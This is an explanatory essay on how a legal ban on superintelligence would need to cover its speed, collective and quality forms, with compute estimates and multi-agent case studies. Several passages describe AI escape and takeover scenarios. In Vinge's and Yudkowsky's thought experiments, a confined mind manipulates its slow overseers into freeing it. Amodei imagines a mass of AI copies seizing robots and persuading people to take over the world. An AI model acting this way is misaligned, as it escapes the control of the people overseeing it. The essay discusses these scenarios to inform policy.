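# Speed, Collective and Quality Superintelligence: What a Ban Must Cover

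## The three forms of superintelligence and the question they pose for a ban

Superintelligence is intellectual ability far above that of any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describing it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and scientific creativity. The word now nearly always refers to a possible AI system, and some people who fear that humans would lose control of such a system want governments to ban it.

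Lawmakers in the United Kingdom and the United States have proposed bans on superintelligence. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers have asked a reluctant government to back it, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, has drafted an international agreement that would work mainly through limits on training and chips.

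Any such law has to state what it bans, which is harder than it looks because machines could far surpass people in several ways. A machine could think as a human does, only much faster. A great many machines of ordinary human ability could work together. Or a single machine could have ideas that no person or team would ever reach. A drafter who considers only the third possibility may write a law that leaves the first two legal.

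Lawyers call this kind of mistake "governance misspecification." It happens when lawmakers regulate a stand-in for the thing they care about, and the stand-in is a poor one from the start or becomes one as the technology changes. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, cites as one example the American export controls of the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. The review also points out that a statutory definition fixes both the scope of a law and the authority of the agency that enforces it.

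### Good's machine and Vinge's dog

The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

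Good compares a machine with one very clever person. A warehouse of machines, each about as able as a decent engineer, does not obviously meet that standard, since no single machine surpasses anybody by much. Good did not think raw speed would be enough either. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he granted that computers were perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once.

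The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished fast minds from deeper ones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed, and he thought even this would be impossible to confine. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the masters. He argued that within some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

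"Strong superhumanity" would be a different sort of mind. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what such a mind would be like, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. I think this comparison settles less than it seems to, because people, unlike dogs, do accumulate insights over a thousand years.

Vinge also suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, so all the main possibilities were in print by 1993. By then he had also objected that any law banning such machines would merely ensure that somebody else gets them first, because the economic and military advantage is so large.

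### Bostrom's three definitions

Bostrom sorted these possibilities into three forms in chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on deliberately limiting AI, quotes the definitions:

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds that together do far better than every existing cognitive system, and do so in a wide range of very general fields.
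- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares being more intelligent to being a better baker, which could mean baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The guide says collective intelligence fits a little awkwardly, since putting many minds together seems to be a means of getting faster or better results rather than a separate way of being clever. Collective intelligence works best on tasks that split into parts, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Quality is the hardest form to picture. The guide compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, since a dog cannot do algebra at any speed. Bostrom expected the forms to excel at different tasks, though he also held that each could eventually lead to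 the others.

The three definitions use different standards of comparison, which matters if they are used in law. Bostrom compares speed and quality superintelligence with a human mind, but he compares collective superintelligence with every cognitive system that now exists, presumably including companies and research fields, which is a much higher bar. In 1998 he had excluded companies and the scientific community from superintelligence altogether, arguing that they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he observed that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A collective of AI systems might escape that objection, because software can combine its members' work into one quick reply.

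### Models, copies and agents

How these forms could arise from present technology depends on how AI models are trained and run. An AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that determine what the function does. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on data or tasks and adjust the weights slightly each time to improve the results. During inference, a computer applies the trained weights to a new input to produce an output.

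Engineers measure training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to set the model's weights. Inference compute depends on how much work the model does afterwards, and a computer's capacity for that work is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

A model's weights are a file, so a developer who has paid for training once can run copies on as many machines as it can afford. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts this "lossless replication" among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. Memory can be copied as well as code, so an operator can duplicate an instance along with everything it has learned on the job, whereas each new human expert takes decades to train.

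A copy becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and a goal to pursue over many steps. Orchestration is the software that divides a job among agents, passes messages between them and merges their results.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence is one fast mind, but a developer with a fast human-level model has little reason to run only one copy. A legislature will usually face thousands of fast copies, each doing its own work for its own customer. It makes sense to count these as speed superintelligence too if they work separately, but copies orchestrated to work together are a collective.

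### Input ceilings and capability ceilings

A law can limit AI with an input ceiling or a capability ceiling. An input ceiling limits what goes into a system. For example, it might bar anyone from training a model with more than a certain number of FLOP, or from owning more than a certain number of advanced chips without a licence. A capability ceiling limits what a system can do or bring about, such as disabling a country's armed forces.

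Inspectors can count inputs before a dangerous system exists, which is a large practical advantage. But inputs measure danger only indirectly, and the export-control figure shows how quickly such a measure can become outdated. An input ceiling can also stop one form of superintelligence and miss another. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes keeping AI at or below the human level partly by restricting its memory, clock speed and electricity, but warns that a system with limited hardware could think at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent.

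A capability ceiling directly targets the capabilities people fear. To enforce one, someone has to decide what counts as "a system" and establish what it can do, preferably before it acts. Testing one copy may reveal very little about what half a million copies could do together.

### Three test cases

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the problem. In the speed case, a company runs one human-level model as 10,000 separate copies, each at 50 times human speed. In the collective case, the company runs the same model as 500,000 coordinated agents at human speed. In the quality case, it trains a new model and runs a single copy at human speed, and that copy solves problems that no team of experts can.

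| Case | What runs | Speed of each copy | Work in one calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10,000 separate copies of a human-level model | 50 times human | 500,000 person-years |
| Collective | 500,000 coordinated agents using the same model | Human | 500,000 person-years |
| Quality | One copy of a new model | Human | One year, on problems beyond any team of experts |

The speed and collective cases use the same total computation. If one copy at human speed needs *c* FLOP/s, the speed case needs 10,000 × 50 × *c* and the collective case needs 500,000 × 1 × *c*, both of which equal 500,000*c*. These figures omit the computation needed for coordination and any loss of chip efficiency from running copies very fast. In the quality case, the new model could need many times *c* and still use a tiny fraction of 500,000*c*.

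The speed and collective cases can produce different results from the same amount of computation. Suppose a problem would take one skilled person ten years, and each step depends on the one before. A single copy in the speed case finishes it in 73 days, while an agent in the collective case needs the full ten years unless the orchestration can divide the work. But copies in the speed case do not pool their findings, so the collective may be much better suited to a project that needs thousands of specialists to fit their work together.

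The cases also differ in that only the quality case requires a new model. If the human-level model already exists and is lawful, a developer can go from one copy of it to 500,000 without training anything.

### Which cases count as superintelligence

Quality superintelligence meets the definitions given by Good, Vinge and Bostrom, provided that the model's ability spans many subjects. It is less clear whether speed and collective superintelligence meet them.

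Genewein and colleagues deliberately set a high bar, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They state that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, so a collective can qualify. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably beat that group in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date because people keep acquiring better tools, which would otherwise keep changing the human standard.

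With 50,000 experts, the imagined group puts in 500,000 person-years, and the superintelligence has about one year to do better. The speed and collective cases each supply exactly the same amount of work in that year. Whether they do better than the group depends on how well the work divides and how well the results fit together. Ten thousand copies that never communicate would have trouble beating a well-run research field on a single problem.

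*Human ≠ AGI (2020)* argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. On that view, a ban on superintelligence is a ban on AGI, which largely removes the drafting problem but prohibits far more. However, the argument relies on a demanding definition of AGI as something more general than a human mind. It does not show that a human-level model, which is what the speed and collective cases use, is already superintelligent.

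A legislature could leave "superintelligence" undefined and let the courts decide which forms a ban covers. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their widely shared "ordinary meaning", which may not match expert usage. To most people, "superintelligence" probably suggests one machine that is smarter than any person. A judge who read the word that way would apply the ban to quality superintelligence but could well exclude the speed and collective forms.

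## Speed: many fast copies of a human-level system

A company with a human-level model can get more work out of it by making each copy think faster or by running more copies. Both use the same chips, so to some extent the company has to choose between them.

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which read and write in tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). A model generates tokens in order, and each token depends on the ones before it. A copy's thinking speed is therefore roughly the number of tokens it generates per second, and total output is that speed multiplied by the number of copies.

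### How chips trade speed for numbers

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, takes the time that a single chip needs per token to be the longer of two times:

time per token = max( *pP* / *B* , 2*Pb* / *C* )

The first is the time to read the model's *P* parameters, or weights, each of which takes up *p* bytes. The chip reads *B* bytes per second, which is its memory bandwidth. The second is the time for the arithmetic. Each parameter requires 2 FLOP for each of the *b* copies that the chip serves at once (the batch size), and the chip performs *C* FLOP per second.

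The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every copy in the batch, so the reading time does not depend on the batch size. Extra copies therefore add almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at a batch size of *pC* / 2*B*. For Nvidia's H100 chip, with two bytes per weight, *C* is about 10¹⁵ and *B* about 3.3 × 10¹², so the best batch size is about 300. A smaller batch leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, while a larger one slows every copy without increasing total output.

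Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a single copy can run. Reading the H100's full 80 gigabytes of memory takes about 24 milliseconds, which allows about 41 tokens per second. To go faster, an operator can split the weights across many chips, so each reads only a share. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and in Erdil's simpler model the delay grows with the square root of the number of chips. Past a certain point, adding chips slows the copy down, so each combination of model and chip has a maximum speed no matter how much the operator spends.

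Running a model near its maximum speed takes far more hardware per token. Erdil calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, can generate at most 122 tokens per second, with 48 H100s serving a single request. At half that speed, 8 chips can serve 58 requests at once. Doubling the speed of each copy therefore cuts the output of each chip from about 440 tokens per second to about 2.5, although an operator who accepted slightly less than the top speed would probably lose far less.

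*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, finds a similar pattern on newer hardware. It models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, total output rises until the rack serves about 870 users at once, and after that each new user only slows down the others. With 25,000 tokens, that point falls to about 130 users, because long inputs need disproportionately more arithmetic. This matters for agents, which accumulate long histories as they work.

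### Deriving the number of copies

A developer that has just trained a model has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it, and a short derivation gives the approximate number.

Generating one token takes about 2*P* FLOP, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. During training, the computer does the same for each token of data, then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust every weight. The backward step costs about twice as much as the forward one, which brings the total to 6*P* per token. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*PD* FLOP. If the training lasts *T* seconds, the hardware delivers 6*PD* / *T* FLOP per second, and when it switches to running the model it can generate

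(6*PD* / *T*) ÷ 2*P* = 3*D* / *T* tokens per second.

The number of copies a developer can run on its training hardware doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionately more hardware both to run and to train in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same hardware can generate about 5.8 million tokens per second. If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, that is enough for about 580,000 copies at human speed, or about 11,600 copies at 50 times human speed. The developer could therefore run either the 500,000 coordinated agents or the 10,000 fast copies from the earlier test cases on its training hardware alone.

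The derivation assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training one. In practice, when running one, they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that they achieve only about 5% to 30% of their rated arithmetic speed. If the training run achieved 40%, the estimate of 580,000 copies would fall to roughly 70,000 to 430,000. The derivation also leaves out the work of reading inputs and the extra arithmetic that long inputs require.

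Other omitted factors would increase speed. Developers often run a model with less precise numbers than they used to train it, so each operation takes less compute. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. In one of Erdil's examples, this halves the time per token.

The figure of 10 tokens per second for a person may matter more than any of these. Epoch AI starts from a human thinking speed of about 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 tokens per second. But it also looks at software tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has timed people doing. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on these tasks for each hour of human work, or about 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work. At that rate, 5.8 million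 tokens per second do the work of only 21,000 to 210,000 people.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Until the middle of 2026, a developer who wanted a very fast model usually had to accept a less capable one. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a coding model that generated more than 1,000 tokens per second, but it was a smaller version of the company's main coding model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 led the intelligence ranking on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the fastest model was Mercury 2, at 809 tokens per second. Mercury 2 was not among the most capable models.

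That changed in August, when OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) described a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens per second. This is up to 14 times the standard speed and relies on unusually large chips from Cerebras. By October OpenAI was also offering a fast version of GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are common in data centres. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that this version generates tokens up to 8 times faster than the standard one.

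The same model can run much faster with different hardware and software. Narahari (2026), in *What Actually Determines LLM Inference Speed in 2026?*, reports that Artificial Analysis measured the same 31-billion-parameter model at 870 tokens per second on one system and 3,431 on another. For comparison, *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens per second for the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

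| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of a human pace of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (implied by the Ultrafast figures) | About 54 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 78 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 75 |
| Mercury 2 | 809 | 81 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | Over 100 |
| 31-billion-parameter model, faster system | 3,431 | 343 |

On this measure, one of the leading models already exceeds the speed case's 50 times human speed. But using the token counts from METR's tasks, 750 tokens per second is only about 3 to 27 times human speed. "Fifty times human speed" is therefore vague, and a law that used the phrase would have to specify how to convert tokens per second into human speed.

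The number of copies is even less certain. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate starts from about 19 trillion tokens per day and combines the two human paces described above. It applies only to tasks AI could already do, so it does not mean GPT-5 could have replaced 7 million employees.

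Epoch AI calculated that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in existence at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input and the high one for requests with 8,000. That would be enough to run 50 million to 2 billion copies at 10 tokens per second each. If a human-level system needed ten times as much computation per token as Kimi K2.6, there would be roughly a tenth as many copies.

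Forecasts for single companies fall within the same broad range. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. *Counting AGIs* quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at ten or more times human speed.

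### Whether speed and numbers are enough to take power

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and has argued that this many copies could overpower the rest of the world.

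*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later essay, asks what a national security adviser should make of such a country. It imagines 50 million geniuses who appear in about 2027 and take ten mental steps for every one a human takes. They could divide themselves among software, cyber operations, physical technology, relationship building and statecraft. Amodei thinks they would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. They would have no bodies, but they could take control of existing robots and vehicles, build new ones, or get people to act for them.

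However, each of Amodei's geniuses is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, so the argument does not rest on speed and numbers alone. If the 50 million were ordinary professionals who thought ten times as fast as other people, they would do the mental work of 500 million, roughly a seventh of the world's workforce. That would make the country a great power, but it is not obvious that it could defeat everyone else. The copies would also be much less alarming if they worked separately for millions of different customers. Amodei allows for copies that work separately and copies that work together, but if they carry out one plan as a country, they are a collective.

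*That Alien Message* (2008), a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, makes the case for speed through fiction. Stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern that encodes a series of pictures. A new picture arrives every ten years, which gives physicists time to work out the laws of the universe that the pictures come from. They eventually conclude that their own world is a simulation on an alien computer.

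The humans then persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet. They read the aliens' physics papers, solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, and trick somebody into mixing vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build better machines, and from then on the humans can act at a reasonable speed. The whole process takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

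Yudkowsky argues in the story that even Einstein came nowhere near using the available observations efficiently, so a mind with plenty of time could infer far more from the same data. This seems right, and it suggests that a fast mind would not soon run out of things to learn. But the story does not isolate the effect of speed, because its humans have an average IQ of 140 and its aliens are rather unintelligent. The humans also think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, a mind would get only 300 days of thought in three days.

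### Experiments, factories and people

A fast copy still has to wait for the rest of the world. Amodei gives a list of things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- Cells, animals, hardware and people operate at their own speeds, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Sometimes the data do not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
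- Some systems are chaotic, so that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Laws, habits and governments slow down changes that would work technically.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on the density of computation.

These limits apply especially to speed. If a ten-year drug project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for cells, animals and patients, copies that think 50 times as fast would finish it in about five years and five weeks (an instance of Amdahl's law). Copies that think 5,000 times as fast would save only another five weeks. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030.

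Amodei still expects large gains in biology. Much of its progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, and many of these are independent, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. Amodei thinks that many more talented, creative researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. In the longer run, they could also find ways around the bottlenecks, such as replacing animal experiments with laboratory methods. But this argument again assumes exceptional talent, which a human-level system may not have.

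Adding more copies can also help less than expected. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so the commenter concluded that adding more now achieves almost nothing. A researcher who had worked on graphene replied that scientists had already done the easy experiments, and that each new one was much harder than the last. If the researcher is right, extra scientists are still worth having, but they will spend more of their time on difficult laboratory work, where fast thinking helps least.

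AI research doesn't need animals or factories, but it does need chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* says that AIs doing research would compete with their own experiments for computing power. It argues that a laboratory should run no copies at all if experiments are the bottleneck and the AI's ideas are no better than the best human researcher's. That conclusion is too strong, since copies can also write code, find faults and stop failing experiments early. OpenAI reports that its researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day.

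The number of copies could also grow a great deal. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The resulting software improvements would not have to wait for manufacturing. The bottlenecks therefore give the least protection in software, where a fast system could also make itself more capable.

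Human slowness can even help a fast system. In another essay from 2026, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. An intruder in a computer network doesn't have to wait for approval, as a company with a new drug does, while the defenders have to notice the intrusion and agree on a response at human speed. A speed superintelligence might therefore take a long time to cure cancer but still be very hard to stop.

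### Copies that make the same mistakes

Ten thousand copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to be wrong about the same things. The effect on a group's judgement can be severe. Suppose that *n* copies each make an estimate, that all the estimates are equally noisy, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

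*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With 10,000 copies and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 3.3. A million copies would do no better, because for large *n* the result is always close to 1/*r*. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce any number of copies to the equivalent of at most 100 independent advisers.

Copies may also duplicate each other's work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* observes that a second copy of a paper or blueprint is worth almost nothing, so more researchers help only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks. Copies that work separately from the same starting point seem especially likely to try the same things.

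The objection is weaker where an operator can easily check answers. For example, an operator can test many candidate programs and needs only one that passes. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is over 99%. But if a blind spot prevents the model from finding the solution at all, more attempts will not help.

Operators can also make the copies differ by giving them different instructions or, as Amodei suggests, by fine-tuning groups of them for particular jobs. New instructions leave the weights unchanged, but fine-tuning is a little more training, so it changes the weights and produces what a strict regulator might call a new model.

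Shared errors among copies would do little to reassure a government that fears losing control. *Superintelligence 5* lists well-aligned goals among the advantages of copying a digital mind, since duplicates can share the same aims. If those aims are dangerous, the whole workforce probably has them. At least one of 10,000 human employees might well refuse an order or warn the authorities, but quite possibly none of 10,000 copies with the same instructions would.

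### What a regulator could observe

Speeding up a model, like copying it, requires no new training. Anthropic's customer guide *Fast mode* describes a service that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast from the same model, with no change in its intelligence or capabilities. Customers turn it on by adding one setting to a request. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* also describes OpenAI's service as a new way to serve an existing model. A regulator that only monitors large training runs or tests new models would miss these speedups.

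The evidence is in how the developer runs the model, so a regulator could ask how many chips the developer has, how it divides them between training and inference, how much electricity they use, and how many tokens they generate. Outsiders can already estimate some of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A regulator that could demand records should be able to do better, though it would have to look beyond the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that others use much of the world's AI computing power.

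A regulator would need to know more than total token output, because chips that generate 5.8 million tokens per second could be running 580,000 copies at human speed, 11,600 copies at 50 times human speed, or a popular chatbot. To tell these apart, the regulator would need logs of how fast each copy runs, how long it keeps working and for whom. A cap on running speed would require the same logs.

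The regulator would also have to keep monitoring a model after approving it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold each year. At that rate, the number of copies of a model could rise tenfold in less than two years, even if nobody retrained it.

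## Collective: large coordinated populations of agents

A developer can avoid much of the duplicated effort of separate copies by orchestrating them as a team. This requires splitting a task, assigning the parts, giving the agents a shared memory, checking their results and merging the ones that pass.

### How orchestration works

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates all of these steps and what happens when they go wrong. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The mathematician Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete version in which a computer could check every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in the programming language Lean.

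In their first, failed attempts, the agents had some early success but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded only once they had Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics (rewriting proofs so that a computer can check them). According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build Prove2Me, the platform's key idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

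An agent that could not prove a statement directly could split it into smaller ones. Other agents then asked the platform which unproved statements were ready for work, so nobody had to assign every task. The tree also served as the team's memory. Each statement had a plain-language description, so agents could find and reuse earlier results, and an agent that had forgotten the state of the project could look it up. Lean checked each proof. Merging was fairly simple because every proof had its own file and a fixed place in the tree.

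*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof using more ordinary tools instead of Prove2Me. Anthropic told one agent to lead and split up the problem, and told the other 999 to expect work from it. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. Each agent wrote proofs on its own branch of the project and submitted them to the main version, where a grading program checked them.

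Anthropic also had to organise the hardware. When it ran whole teams on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. It solved this by giving each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine.

### Where the gains come from

With more agents, a team can work on more parts of a problem at once and try more approaches to each. When OpenAI set its agents to work on a famous problem about fluids in September 2026, some groups looked for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, while others looked for a case in which it breaks down. Most of these groups could fail without harming the project.

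Specialisation helps even if every agent has the same weights. A model can only attend to a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works on one small theorem can fill that space with relevant material while the lead agent keeps track of the overall plan. Agents can also have different tools or training. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that a team of agents can produce even if none of them could do so alone. One agent plans the work and sends a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse trends, and the first combines the results.

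Checking matters more as a project grows, because errors accumulate. Anthropic's Fermat proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If agents got each one right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors and no checking, the chance of a correct proof would be 0.999²⁹⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion. If a checker caught 999 of every 1,000 errors and the agents corrected them, the chance would rise to about 97%.

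Lean is a very good checker, but it covers only mathematics and some software. A team of agents writing a business strategy has to rely on human reviewers, real-world results or other agents. Agents that are copies of the same model as the author are a weaker check because they are likely to share its blind spots.

### Amdahl's law

Adding agents speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit. Suppose that *N* agents can share a fraction *p* of a job equally, while the remaining steps have to happen one after another. If one agent would take one unit of time to do everything, the team takes 1 − *p* for the sequential part and *p* / *N* for the shared part. Therefore

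speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *N*).

If *p* is 0.95, the sequential 5% takes just as long however large the team is, so no team can finish more than 20 times faster than a single agent. Nineteen agents reach half that maximum. The 500,000 human-speed agents in the collective case finish 19.999 times faster than one, so nearly all of them add almost no speed.

Now suppose that 10,000 agents, each running at 50 times human speed, divide the same work in the same way. They finish 19.96 times faster than one such agent would, and so about 1,000 times faster than one human-speed agent. A project that would take one person 100 years would take the larger, slower team five years and this team about 37 days.

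Both teams use the same total computation. The fast agents are now a collective too, because they share a project, so the comparison isolates the effect of speed. The size of that effect depends on how much of the work the agents can share:

| Share of the work that agents can divide | Speed-up from 500,000 agents at human speed | Speed-up from 10,000 agents at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
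| 95% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 45,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 | 455,000 |
| 100% | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Equal computation therefore gives equal power only if the work divides perfectly. A regulator who measured only the two teams' total computation would treat them as the same, even though one could be 50 times faster at a project with a modest sequential part.

*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other.

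Amdahl's law is generous to large teams in one respect, because it leaves out the cost of coordination. Suppose that each extra agent sends messages that everyone has to read, and that this adds a fixed amount *k* to the project's length. The time becomes

(1 − *p*) + *p* / *N* + *kN*,

which is shortest when *N* is the square root of *p* / *k*. If *p* is 0.95 and *k* is only a millionth of the time one agent would need for the whole job, the best team has about 975 agents and finishes 19 times faster than one. A team of 500,000 would spend so long reading messages that it would be less than twice as fast as a single agent.

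Good orchestration lowers *k* by giving agents a shared tree or database where they look up only what they need, and it raises *p* by splitting the problem well. The law also assumes that the job stays the same size, but a developer with more agents will often attempt something larger, and the extra work may be easier to share.

### Results in mathematics

The largest published example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

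OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could send each other messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems and showed them the Euler solution. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

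The agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If the successful group produced all of these, each agent sent about three messages an hour and generated about 48,000 tokens per message. The agents evidently spent most of their effort on their own work.

The 130 billion tokens of mathematics generated in four days amount to more than 2,000 working years of thought at the human pace used earlier, 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day. The token counts from METR's software tasks give a lower figure, roughly 65 to 650 working years.

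People helped more than the phrase "10,000 autonomous agents" might suggest. OpenAI's staff chose which problems to give more agents and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared this role to that of a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups".

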